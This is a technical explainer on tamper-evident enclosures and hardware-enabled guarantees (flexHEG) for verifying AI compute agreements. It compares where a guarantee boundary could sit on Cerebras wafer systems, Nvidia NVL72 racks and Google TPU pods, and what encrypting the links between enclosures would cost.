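# Tamper-evident boundaries for wafer-scale, rack-scale and pod-scale AI systems

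## What a guarantee boundary is and why its size is in question

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia, while Google designs its own tensor processing units (TPUs). Training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators working together, and very few companies can make them, so people who work on AI governance regard them as a good place to check promises about AI. If two governments agreed to limit the computation used to train any one model, each could in principle check compliance by examining what the other's accelerators had computed. But a close examination would expose commercial and military secrets, and rival states have no inspector they would all trust with that access.

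One answer is hardware that does the checking on the spot and reports only the result. The main proposal of this kind is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. David "davidad" Dalrymple originated the concept, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first of three reports for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, sets it out. A guarantee processor, small and simple enough for outsiders to audit, observes the accelerator and signs statements about its use. In some versions it can also restrict that use. A secure enclosure, which is a physical shell with seals or sensors, surrounds the guarantee processor, the accelerator and its memory. The guarantee boundary is the edge of this enclosure. Nobody should be able to tamper with the hardware inside it undetected, and a verifier trusts nothing outside it.

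Many server chips already support attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running. A guarantee processor would also sign statements about the work itself. Suppose a developer wants to show that training a model took fewer than L floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual measure of computation). Each guarantee processor counts the operations behind every intermediate result and sends the count with the result, as a kind of receipt. A later guarantee processor can combine receipts showing that devices A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z operations into one receipt for the total, then reduce that to "less than L". The developer has to disclose only this final statement.

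Keeping one running total per device can count the same operations twice. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second report of the series, give the example of an accelerator that performs 2,000 operations on a result and passes it to a second accelerator, which performs 1,000 more and passes it back. The first accelerator would then record 5,000 operations when the true figure is 3,000. They propose that every guarantee processor keep a separate count for each source that could have influenced its data. For a million sources, these counts would take up roughly 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators routinely exchange.

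Claims about what did not happen are harder to establish. To prove that it ran no forbidden training, a developer has to account for the whole capacity of its data centres, with receipts for permitted work or idleness that add up to everything the machines could have done. If an accelerator's record is false, some of that capacity is unaccounted for and could have been used for forbidden training.

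The enclosure matters because an attacker who extracts the signing key can sign anything, and one who resets the operation counter can get a genuine signature on a false number. Software protections do little against someone with physical access to the machine. Petrie and Aarne note that, when they wrote, Nvidia did not claim its own attestation scheme could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

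### Evidence of tampering and response to it

An enclosure can deal with an intruder in two ways. A tamper-evident enclosure is built so that opening or altering it leaves signs that an inspector or a remote check can find. A tamper-responsive one detects the intrusion as it happens and reacts, for example by erasing the keys or by permanently disabling the accelerator. (An intermediate option derives the signing key from physical irregularities in the enclosure wall, so that breaking the wall destroys the key.)

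The protection a verifier needs depends on whether the owner's promise concerns past or future use. Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is sufficient for claims about past use. The verifier can trust the records if the seals are intact at the next inspection. Broken seals would make the records worthless, and the owner would have to explain the breach. For future use, FlexHEG would allow an owner to make a binding commitment, a rule that the owner adopts voluntarily and then cannot revoke for a fixed period. With tamper evidence alone, the owner could cut the enclosure open during that period and disconnect the guarantee processor, and the breach would be discovered only after the accelerators were running without limits. A binding commitment therefore needs an enclosure that disables the accelerator before an attacker can get past the guarantee processor.

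Data theft is an intermediate case. The enclosure has to erase keys and data immediately, but it need not destroy the chip as long as someone learns of the breach and takes the machine out of trusted use. Petrie and Aarne suggest having each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal and investigating whenever a signal stops.

Tamper evidence is the cheaper option, since it probably needs neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism. However, according to *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an earlier interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), it is suitable only if somebody can inspect the GPUs and the response to misuse can wait until they do.

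The same division applies to the adversaries each enclosure must resist. A covert adversary will cheat only if it can avoid being caught, while an overt one does not care about being caught. Petrie and Aarne treat a company under domestic regulation as covert. It would have to confine the scheme to a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers, and to a few devices that it could plausibly report as lost. (Their precedent is Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which involved dozens of employees.) A state that has accepted verification under a treaty is also covert, since a state willing to defect openly would have no need to fool the verifier, but it might assign hundreds of specialists to the job and may have helped design the enclosure. The overt adversary is a state that has decided to break its commitments publicly, and it could assign thousands of experts to disable the guarantee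 processors in its whole stock of accelerators.

The seals do not have to be perfect against a covert adversary. Petrie and Aarne concede that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but argue that it would be hard to defeat them on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without anybody noticing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an engineering review of twenty proposed mechanisms, similarly recommends aiming for the kind of assurance that the International Atomic Energy Agency provides for nuclear material rather than absolute tamper-proofing. This seems right, but Petrie and Aarne's argument depends on there being many seals, and a covert attacker has fewer to defeat if the same accelerators are housed in fewer, larger enclosures.

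The case for enclosures is weaker against overt adversaries. Petrie and Aarne think nation-states can likely compromise the best enclosures now available, and they find the cost per device hard to estimate. Their research plan therefore starts with a tamper-evident enclosure, to be ready in one to three years, and gives lower priority to anything stronger.

### How much of this exists

FlexHEG is a set of designs with a few partial demonstrations, and Petrie and colleagues themselves describe it as "technically quite ambitious". The 2024 interim report mentioned a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf components for less than $5,000 a unit, which its makers did not intend to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne refer to a prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of an accelerator's power use. In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad divided the problem into six components,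 including a physical perimeter with sensors for every way of breaking through it, and said that not all six were solved. The start-up TamperSec develops secure enclosures for AI hardware, according to a job advertisement posted by jonathan h on the forum LessWrong, and was hiring engineers to design and prototype the tamper-detection layers.

Ansari classifies on-chip metering of computation, including flexHEG, as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototypes. That slightly understates the demonstrations above, though none of them is a secure, complete system. Ansari also repeats an earlier estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that sufficiently wide deployment would then take four more years. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. No rack-scale system of this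 kind is known to be in use, so what follows about sealing real machines is largely inferred from published designs and facts about the hardware.

### The sizes on offer

According to Petrie and Aarne, the boundary could contain a single chip, a single accelerator board, several accelerators in a tray, many accelerators in a rack, or something larger, up to an entire data centre. The preferred design in the 2024 interim report put a secure processor on every accelerator and an enclosure around the circuit board, on the grounds that this was the simplest way to make sure that every accelerator carried the guarantees. The report mentioned chip-sized and server-sized enclosures as alternatives, and a footnote described data-centre security as an extreme case outside its scope. By 2025 the board was no longer the preferred boundary, and the overview report allows for several chips in one enclosure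 under a single guarantee processor.

The choice, according to Petrie and Aarne, trades off security, maintenance and time to readiness.

Small enclosures are mostly more secure than large ones. To alter logic protected at the chip level, an attacker would probably need something like a focused ion beam machine, which cuts and rewires circuits at nanometre scale. A large enclosure has more surface that could contain a flaw, and one breach gives access to every accelerator inside.

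Maintenance supports the same conclusion. The more accelerators an enclosure holds, the more likely it is that one will fail, but for security it would be best never to open the enclosure once it is closed. The designers could include spare accelerators and leave failed ones in place, but how well that works depends on how the machine is wired.

Time to readiness, by contrast, strongly favors a larger boundary. Building the protection into the chip or its board requires the manufacturer's help and a new hardware generation. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to get such changes into all the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older accelerators to drop out of frontier use, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A large enclosure can follow the standard dimensions of a server tray or rack rather than fit closely around a particular chip, and it can go around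 accelerators that buyers already own.

These options can be combined. Petrie and Aarne like the idea of a chip-sized enclosure inside a larger one, where the outer shell makes it harder to bring tools up to the inner one. Speaking of *the* boundary is therefore a simplification, but a useful one, because for any given claim the verifier relies on some outermost limit.

The position of the boundary also determines which data crosses it. An attacker can't reach data that stays inside as long as the enclosure is intact. Data that leaves needs encryption to keep it secret and authentication to reveal any alteration. Otherwise, the verifier has to assume that the owner can read and change it.

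### When one board is no longer one machine

A board was a natural unit to enclose when each board was one machine. It held an accelerator and its memory, most of the traffic ran between those two, and a slower connection led to everything else. An enclosure around the board would have contained most of the traffic and crossed only the slower connection. That description already fit less well for Nvidia's H100, the standard accelerator of 2023 and 2024. Petrie and Aarne give about 3 terabytes per second between the chip and its memory, 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, which connects a GPU to its neighbours, and 128 gigabytes per second over the connection that leads to the wider network. A board-sized enclosure contains the memory traffic, but NVLink crosses its boundary with seven times the bandwidth of the network connection.

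Cerebras makes a single processor out of a whole silicon wafer. Nvidia's NVL72 racks join 72 GPUs so that they act as one machine, and Google's TPU pods do something similar across many racks. The computing in these newer machines isn't done by one accelerator on one board, so it is unclear where the boundary should go.

The boundary does not necessarily have to grow with the machine. The flexHEG reports assumed from the start that a large computation would spread over many enclosures. Guarantee processors would encrypt and authenticate the data that passes between them and attach their receipts, so that many small boundaries could support one claim about a whole training run.

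A larger enclosure therefore needs a more specific justification. The links might be so fast that encrypting them is impractical. Some of the work might happen between the boards. Petrie and Aarne observe that a network switch that computes on the data passing through it would have to become a flexHEG device itself, since it could not work on data it was unable to decrypt. Or the machine might have no smaller part that could practically be enclosed, which is an obvious worry with a wafer. Whether any of these reasons applies depends on the hardware and may differ from one machine to the next.

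Some proposals start from the whole cluster rather than the accelerator. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the uplink that connects a data centre to the outside world. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveys eight proposals for international AI agreements and covers on-chip mechanisms alongside human inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, off-chip measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared workloads. An enclosure used with some of these other measures has to provide less evidence on its own, which also affects how large it must be.

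## What is inside a wafer system, an NVL72 rack and a TPU pod

A guarantee boundary has to contain every part in which an attacker could read or change unencrypted model data. For a language model, those data are mainly the weights (the numbers learned in training), the activations (intermediate results passed between layers) and the key-value cache (a running record of the text processed so far). Operators normally encrypt data in storage and on the network. But a chip has to decrypt data before it can work on them (Dotson, 2026, *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*), so the memory beside a working processor normally holds them unencrypted.

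Many parts of an AI machine never touch model data. A power supply or a water pipe matters to a verifier mainly as an opening in the enclosure. Network adapters and switches are harder to classify because data pass through them without staying. Management controllers hold no weights, but they can load new software onto the parts that do. The three machines differ in how they distribute these parts and in which ones a technician can remove.

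### Cerebras: one wafer per module

Cerebras's processor takes up almost all of a 300-millimetre wafer, which other chip makers would cut into many separate chips. According to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026), the third version, the WSE-3, has 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of memory, all on the wafer. A GPU keeps most of its working data in memory stacks next to the processor, but the wafer has no such stacks, so its working data stays on the wafer until it goes to another machine.

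The CS-3 puts one WSE-3 in a liquid-cooled chassis 16 rack units (about 71 centimetres) high. Inside, a package that Cerebras' *CS-3 System* calls the engine block feeds power straight into the face of the wafer and cools it with a closed internal water loop. Technicians can replace the power supplies and cooling parts, none of which hold model data, while the machine runs. The data connection carries 1.2 terabits (150 gigabytes) per second. Two CS-3s fit in a rack, but ServeTheHome describes the result as little more than two independent systems. For sealing, a CS-3 is therefore much like the old accelerator board, but bigger and heavier.

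Cerebras announced the CS-4 in August 2026, changing the packaging more than the processor. The processor, now named WSE-3 Turbo, is the same wafer design at twice the clock speed, still with 44 gigabytes of memory. A CS-4 rack holds three wafers, each in a module that Cerebras calls a backpack. The backpack plugs into the rear of the rack and also contains power conversion, liquid cooling, input and output, and control electronics. Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*, an undated product page, puts the first shipments in "this quarter".

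The front of the rack supplies power. According to Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026), each backpack can draw on up to 30 power-supply modules, which convert alternating current at up to 277 volts to direct current at 54.5 volts. The last stage of conversion takes place inside the backpack, about half a millimetre from the wafer. Water manifolds run up the sides of the rack and connect to each backpack through valves that a technician can disconnect without draining the system. Cerebras designed this arrangement so that a data centre can swap a backpack without disturbing the shared water or network lines. The backpack is therefore a field-replaceable unit, a part that a technician can exchange on site without returning the whole machine. It is also a convenient unit to seal, because it contains every wafer-side part that handles unencrypted model data.

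Input-output modules sit along the top and bottom edges of each wafer. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) describes them as cards that translate Cerebras's own signalling into standard Ethernet. They use field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose logic an operator can change by loading a new configuration. The modules can connect to ordinary Ethernet switches outside the backpacks, or they can link backpacks directly in a chain and forward data meant for wafers further along. Cerebras also made them upgradeable in the field so that customers can adopt new network standards. So the only data path into the wafer runs through a removable part with reprogrammable logic. Leaving the modules outside an enclosure would expose whatever the wafer sends unencrypted, but including them would make upgrades much harder.

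The wafer's cores exchange up to 53.5 petabytes per second among themselves, about 178,000 times the 300 gigabytes per second that the links off the wafer carry. Cerebras often compares the larger number with the 260 terabytes per second of Nvidia's newest rack. The comparison favors the wafer, because Cerebras adds up the traffic of 900,000 cores, at roughly 59 gigabytes per second each, whereas Nvidia counts only the links between GPUs and not the traffic inside them. Only the 300 gigabytes per second would cross an enclosure around the wafer, and this is a third of the NVLink bandwidth of a single H100, even though the wafer is the largest processor on the market.

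Its weakness is memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters (individual weights). Xie and colleagues estimate that running it at its full context of a million tokens would take around 20 wafers, and that serving 256 requests at once would take around 40. The lower estimate is consistent with the size of the model. If each parameter takes up four bits, the weights alone come to 800 gigabytes, which would fill a little over 18 wafers. Twenty wafers would occupy nearly seven CS-4 racks.

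The wafers work as a pipeline. Each holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next, so the weights stay in place and the traffic between wafers is mainly activations. Cerebras presents this as a way to keep the heavy communication on the silicon. An enclosure around one wafer would therefore protect only about a twentieth of the model, and verifying a statement about the whole model would require combining receipts from all twenty enclosures. Similarly, the CS-3's advertised capacity of 24 trillion parameters "on a single logical device" must extend beyond one wafer, which could not store a model anywhere near that size.

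Some of the computation may not happen on Cerebras hardware. Cerebras is working with AMD and Amazon on arrangements in which another firm's accelerators process the user's prompt and the wafers generate the answer. The accelerators then have to send the key-value cache they build to the wafers. A verifier who sealed only the wafers would miss the prompt processing. The number of wafers per model should eventually fall, because Cerebras plans to stack conventional memory on top of the wafer in the CS-6, two generations from now, which would let each system hold more of a model.

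### NVL72: one machine in 27 trays

By contrast, Nvidia's NVL72 racks contain plenty of memory, but the parts that act as one machine are in many separate drawers. Nvidia's *System Hardware & Components* describes the GB300 version, which has 72 GPUs in 18 removable drawers called compute trays. Each compute tray holds four GPUs and two CPUs. Nine more trays contain the switches that connect the GPUs to one another.

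Nearly all the stored model data is in the compute trays. Each tray has 1,152 gigabytes of fast memory attached to its GPUs, another terabyte attached to its CPUs, and five solid-state drives. One drive holds the operating system, and the other four usually serve as a local cache. Both kinds of memory lose their contents soon after the power goes off, but the drives keep theirs, so someone who removed a tray could take any model weights that the operator's software had cached on its drives without encryption.

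The tray also has its own external network connections. Four ConnectX-8 network adapters, one per GPU, carry up to 800 gigabits per second each to GPUs in other racks. A separate BlueField-3 processor handles traffic to storage and to customers. It runs independently of the tray's CPUs and includes a management controller through which operators can set up and manage the machine. The BlueField is sensitive both because it handles data entering and leaving the tray and because it can be a route for changing the software. A sealed tray would need to either enclose the BlueField and have the guarantee processor monitor it, or treat it as hostile.

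NVLink is a scale-up link, a very fast connection that lets several accelerators act as one machine. The network adapters connect to the scale-out network, a slower network that joins such machines together. Counting both directions, each GB300 GPU gets 1,800 gigabytes per second over NVLink and 200 gigabytes per second over its network adapter, so the scale-up link is nine times faster.

The route NVLink takes matters most for sealing. The nine switch trays hold two switch chips each, 18 in total. Every GPU has 18 NVLink connections, one to each switch chip, so no NVLink traffic stays inside a compute tray. Even two GPUs a few centimetres apart in the same tray send their NVLink data out through the back of the tray, through a switch tray elsewhere in the rack, and back in. An enclosure around the compute tray would contain the traffic between each GPU and its memory, but 7.2 terabytes per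 second of NVLink bandwidth would cross its wall, 24 times what crosses the wall of a CS-4 backpack.

The switch trays store no weights, but everything the GPUs exchange over NVLink passes through them, in whatever form the GPUs send it. The trays also run their own operating system, so an attacker could try to alter their software as well as their hardware. Behind them is a copper backplane made of cable cartridges, which are blocks of cable that the trays plug into. Cerebras, a competitor with an incentive to make the wiring sound unwieldy, says the Vera Rubin version has roughly 5,000 cables. The cables store no data, but a person who tapped one would see whatever the GPUs had not encrypted.

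The rest of the rack handles no model data. Eight power shelves with six supplies each feed a shared busbar, and the whole rack can draw up to 142 kilowatts. Pipes carry liquid coolant to the trays, and there are leak detectors on each tray and on the rack. Two small switches connect the parts to the operator's management network. A verifier would worry about these switches, as well as the management controllers, because they carry instructions.

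An enclosure around the whole rack would contain the GPUs, the switches and all the cartridges, so no NVLink connection would cross it. The network adapters would still reach outside, with a combined bandwidth of 14.4 terabytes per second in both directions, about a ninth of the 130 terabytes per second that NVLink provides inside the rack. That traffic would leave the enclosure whether the wall was around the tray or the rack, so the larger enclosure would hide NVLink but would not help with anything the rack sends elsewhere.

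Memory gives less reason to enclose the whole rack. The same 1.6-trillion-parameter model, at four bits per parameter, would fit in the GPU memory of one compute tray with about 350 gigabytes to spare. Operators spread models over more GPUs to run them faster and serve more users, but they don't have to do so to store the weights. Training needs more memory, because the machine must also store gradients and the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for every weight. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter in total. At that rate the model would need 25.6 terabytes, more than the 20.7 terabytes of GPU memory in a GB300 rack.

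Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to GB300, is now shipping. It also has 72 GPUs but twice the NVLink bandwidth, at 260 terabytes per second for the rack. Racks are already running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, according to a November 2026 item by the Chinese outlet TMTPost, *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports quarterly sales of $20 billion for the platform. Nvidia put its total data-centre revenue for the same quarter at $107.6 billion, so most of that revenue came from other products, presumably mainly older racks and networking equipment. Any scheme for sealing NVL72 machines would have to deal with both generations for years. It would also have to allow for rising bandwidth, since a tray-sized enclosure around four Rubin GPUs would have twice as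 much NVLink bandwidth crossing its wall as one around four GPUs of the previous generation.

### TPU pods: one machine in up to 144 racks

Google's scale-up links run between racks as well as within them, and join a set of TPU racks into one machine called a pod. The current generation of TPU is Ironwood, which Google also sells as TPU7x. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* describes it as the latest TPU available to customers, and in November 2026 Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon". An Ironwood pod has up to 9,216 chips in 144 racks.

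In an Ironwood rack, the chips are in trays of four, with 192 gibibytes (about 206 gigabytes) of memory per chip. *TPU Rack Overview* (Makhija, 2025), a set of slides by a TPU systems architect at Google, shows the CPUs in separate host trays, which PCIe cables connect to the TPU trays. Each group of four chips has one CPU host, and training data from storage reach the chips through it. Google Cloud's documentation suggests moving activations or training statistics into the host's memory when the chips run short of space. The host therefore holds unencrypted model data, which an enclosure around the TPU tray alone would not protect. On a GB300, one small enclosure can cover both the CPU and the GPUs because they share a tray.

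The rack also contains a network switch, optical patch panels, rectifiers that convert 416-volt alternating current, a battery backup unit, liquid manifolds and a monitoring tray. Of these, only the switch and the patch panels carry model data, and the panels merely pass light from one fibre to another.

The 64 chips in a rack form what Google calls a cube, with four chips along each edge. Every chip has six links, one to each neighbour in three dimensions. Google joins opposite faces of the grid so that each line of chips forms a ring, an arrangement called a 3D torus. Makhija counts 64 links on circuit boards, 80 over copper cables and 96 over optical fibre. The circuit-board and copper links stay inside the rack, while the fibres leave it, 16 from each of the cube's six faces.

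The four chips on a tray have a total of 24 link connections. Eight of these stay on the tray and 16 leave it, so a tray-sized enclosure would contain a third of the connections. A rack-sized enclosure would contain three quarters. Containing all of them would require an enclosure around the whole pod, including the optical switches.

An Ironwood rack and a GB300 rack can send out comparable amounts of data. Each of the Ironwood rack's fibre links carries 100 gigabytes per second each way, for a total of 9.6 terabytes per second each way, against 7.2 for the GB300 rack's adapters. The data-centre network adds only another 0.8 terabytes per second to the Ironwood total. Most of what leaves the Ironwood rack is therefore scale-up traffic within one machine, whereas the GB300 rack sends out scale-out traffic between machines. Nvidia's fast links end at the rack, which makes it a natural boundary,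 but Google's continue between racks to the edge of the pod.

The fibres run to optical circuit switches in separate racks. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 96 fibre links of a cube go to 48 switches. Each switch takes a matching pair from opposite faces, so it can close the rings of the torus or extend them into another cube. Tiny movable mirrors inside the switch steer the light from one fibre to another. They take milliseconds to move and then stay in place while the data flow. Each TPU contains its own router, so the switch doesn't need to read addresses or store anything, unlike an NVLink switch, which has to receive the data electronically and send them on.

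An optical switch thus stores no model data, though the light passing through it carries it. The switch matters to a verifier because whoever controls its mirrors decides which racks form a machine. If a verifier assumes that racks 1 to 32 worked on a declared job, somebody has to make sure that rack 33 wasn't connected in place of rack 7.

The earlier TPU v3 pod, from 2018, had 1,024 chips with fixed wiring, and Google couldn't use any of them until all the chips and cables were installed and working. TPU v4 introduced the optical switches, which Google's engineers described in the 2023 paper *TPU v4: An Optically Reconfigurable Supercomputer*. They wanted a building block small enough to wire with cheap electrical cables. The natural cube sizes for the grid were 64 and 512 chips, and they chose 64 because those chips and their 16 hosts fit comfortably in one rack, while 512 would have needed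 several. Cabling costs and floor space therefore determined the size of the cube, which makes it a slightly fragile basis for a security boundary.

Since then Google has been able to connect whichever cubes are free to run a job. Customers rent a slice, which can be anything from four chips to the whole pod. An Ironwood pod can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each on 128 of its cubes and keep the other 16 as spares. A shell built around the racks of one slice would be in the wrong place for the next job. The sensible units to enclose are those that stay fixed between jobs, such as the tray, the rack and the whole pod.

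A single computation can span several pods, so some training runs will extend beyond the enclosure, however large it is. Jouppi and colleagues report that Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several TPU v5p pods of 8,960 chips each, in more than one data centre. The pods processed different portions of the data in parallel and combined their results over the ordinary network.

In the next generation, a cube may no longer fit in one rack. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that a TPU 8t pod has 9,600 chips in 300 racks, or 32 chips per rack. If Google keeps the 64-chip cube, each cube will take up two racks, and some of its internal links will have to run between them. TPU 8i, which Google designed for running models rather than training them, drops the torus. Copper cables fully connect eight trays of four chips into a group, and optical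 switches join up to 36 groups into a pod (Gupta and Mugazambi, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, 2026). The tightly connected unit would then be the 32-chip group.

TPU 8tx, another member of the family, is meant for customers who want to keep their models and data confidential. It uses the same silicon as the 8t, with AMD processors as hosts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. Dotson reports that it has a secure enclave in hardware to isolate weights and sensitive data. Such an enclave mainly keeps other software away from the data. It is not a physical shell and would not show an inspector whether someone had opened the tray. This will matter more now that Google has begun to let customers install TPUs in their own data centres (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*), because only Google could physically tamper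 with a TPU when they were all in its own buildings.

### Four units that one board used to combine

When an accelerator board was a whole machine, the same unit did the computing, held the model, and was the one to replace and to seal. In newer machines, different units can fill these four roles. A Cerebras backpack is a good unit to replace and to seal, but it holds only a fraction of a large model. A GB300 compute tray can hold the whole model and is easy to replace, but its GPUs work as part of a rack and cannot use NVLink without the switch trays. On Ironwood, the unit that computes is a slice set by the scheduler, which can change from day to day.

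The table compares the machines when serving a 1.6-trillion-parameter model at four bits per parameter. The Cerebras figure is an estimate by Xie and colleagues. The other two are based on the memory sizes above, with some allowance on Ironwood for data besides the weights. The last column is inferred from the hardware layout, since Cerebras, Nvidia and Google do not offer sealed versions of these units.

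| Machine | Unit that computes | Unit that holds a whole model | Unit that is replaced | Unit that could be sealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS-3 | One wafer, or several in a pipeline | About 20 chassis | Power supplies and cooling parts | The chassis |
| CS-4 | One wafer, or several in a pipeline | About 20 backpacks, in seven racks | Backpack or input-output module | The backpack |
| GB300 NVL72 | The rack of 72 GPUs | One compute tray | Compute tray or switch tray | The compute tray, with NVLink crossing the wall, or the rack |
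| Ironwood pod | A slice of 4 to 9,216 chips | About two TPU trays | TPU tray or host tray | A TPU tray together with its host, or the rack, with scale-up links crossing the wall in both cases; otherwise the pod |

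## Joining small enclosures by encryption or enclosing the links

A link between two accelerators must either lie entirely inside an enclosure or carry data that the hardware at each end encrypts and authenticates. A verifier therefore needs a larger enclosure only where encryption is unavailable or impractical, or where a device in the middle of the link has to read the data.

An attacker with access to an unprotected link can copy model weights. An owner who wants to exceed a limit on training computation could splice an accelerator with no guarantee processor into the link, send it part of the work and feed its results back, and nobody would count those operations. The owner could also alter a receipt on its way to the next guarantee processor, or record an old receipt and send it again. Cutting the link is also easy, but it would only stop the owner's own work.

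The standard defence is AES-GCM, which encrypts data and reveals any alteration. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how Nvidia uses it. The sender encrypts each message with a secret key and a counter, then attaches a tag computed from the encrypted message. If anyone alters the message, the tag no longer matches. The receiver uses its own copy of the counter rather than the one the sender transmits, so a recorded message sent again also fails the check. An accelerator spliced into the link can't read the messages or forge valid ones unless it gets the key.

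Encryption doesn't hide how much data moves or when, which might tell an eavesdropper something about the workload. Its security also depends on the counter never repeating under the same key. Petrie and Aarne warn that a single repetition could let an attacker infer the key. So the key, the counter and the encryption circuits all have to be inside the enclosure, where data can be encrypted before it leaves.

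### How the enclosures agree on keys

Two enclosures can use AES-GCM only if they share a secret key, and the owner of the machines must not learn it. Petrie and Aarne propose a protocol that sets up these keys for a whole cluster. It relies on public-key cryptography, in which each device publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt a message to it, while only the device can decrypt the result. This is too slow for model data, so the devices use it only to exchange the AES-GCM keys, called session keys. The protocol has seven steps:

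1. A declared graph lists which devices may send data to which others, with a unique ID for each device.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the graph and lists the devices it will need to send data to.
3. It obtains the public keys of those devices, either from an outside governance system that has to approve the connections or from a table stored locally.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuits that encrypt its outgoing data.
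5. It encrypts the session key with the public key of each approved recipient and sends out the copies.
6. The recipients decrypt the session keys they receive. They can also check that the sender has approval.
7. They load the approved keys into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

The main policy choice is in step 3, where an outside governance system could set limits on bandwidth or time when it approves a connection. If every device needed approval, the system would also have a record of each cluster's configuration before the work began. It could enforce an agreed cap on the number of accelerators in a training run, because an accelerator outside the approved group could not decrypt the data. But the record would expose how each side arranges its clusters, and whoever ran the system could stop any job by withholding approval.

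A local table avoids that dependence, but somebody has to compile it, and a false entry would admit a device without a genuine guarantee processor. Manufacturers normally provide such tables, and Nvidia already supports this for data centres with no outside connection. For agreements between states, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the manufacturing process publish its own table, so that third parties can compare them.

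The protocol's main weakness comes from step 4, where each sender uses one session key for all its recipients. AI workloads often send the same data to many devices, and a shared key lets the sender encrypt that data only once. Suppose compute tray A sends to trays B, C and D. An attacker who breaks into B obtains A's session key and can then read what A sends to C and D by tapping their links. The attacker can also send C a false message that appears to come from A.

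How much one compromised enclosure exposes depends on which enclosures communicate with each other. In an NVL72 rack with an enclosure around each compute tray, any tray may need to send to any other, so one compromised tray could hold the keys of the other 17. An attacker who also tapped the cables could then read all the NVLink traffic between trays. In a pipeline of Cerebras wafers, each wafer normally receives data from just one other, so a compromised backpack would hold only one key besides its own. Declaring only the connections that a job needs would limit the damage in either case.

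As a partial remedy, Petrie and Aarne suggest that the sender periodically sign a summary of its recent messages with its private key, which never leaves its enclosure. B could still forge a message from A, but not A's signature, so the next check would reveal the forgery. Signing doesn't prevent eavesdropping. Separate keys for each pair of devices would, but the sender would have to encrypt the same data once for every recipient.

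### What it costs to encrypt a fast link

Petrie and Aarne make a rough estimate of the computation that encryption requires. AES with a 256-bit key takes about 50 operations per byte, and they allow half as much again for authentication, for a total of 75. An H100 exchanges 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, so encrypting all of it takes

900 × 10⁹ × 75 = 6.75 × 10¹³ operations per second.

The H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit integers, so encryption would need about 3% of its capacity. The table shows the same calculation for other links, each as a share of one H100's capacity so that the rows are comparable. The Rubin figure is based on the rack's 260 terabytes per second divided among 72 GPUs, and the Ironwood figure on six links per chip at 100 gigabytes per second each way.

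| Data to encrypt | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Operations per second (trillions) | Share of one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, link to the wider network | 128 | 9.6 | 0.5% |
| Cerebras CS-4, all links off one wafer | 300 | 22.5 | 1.1% |
| H100, NVLink | 900 | 67.5 | 3.4% |
| Ironwood TPU, links to other TPUs | 1,200 | 90 | 4.5% |
| H100, memory | 3,000 | 225 | 11.4% |
| Rubin GPU, NVLink | 3,600 | 270 | 13.6% |

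(In the line for the H100's network link, Petrie and Aarne print the memory bandwidth by mistake, but their answer of 0.5% is correct for 128 gigabytes per second.)

Of the three newer machines, the wafer needs the least computation to protect. One Rubin GPU has twelve times as much traffic to encrypt as a wafer, and a Rubin rack would need the equivalent of about ten H100s for encryption. Because a Rubin GPU is much faster than an H100, it would lose less than 13.6% of its own capacity. How much less is hard to say, because Nvidia gives Rubin's headline speed in 4-bit operations, which are not comparable with the 8-bit operations used in this estimate.

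These percentages are probably too low for encryption in software. The H100's 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second come from circuits that multiply matrices, whereas AES mostly substitutes, shuffles and combines individual bytes. The chip's general-purpose units would have to do that work, and they manage about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, almost exactly as many as encrypting NVLink would require. One instruction can process several bytes at once, so encryption would not use all of that capacity, but it would take far more than 3%. It would take an even larger share on Rubin, which has four times the H100's NVLink bandwidth but only about twice its general-purpose speed.

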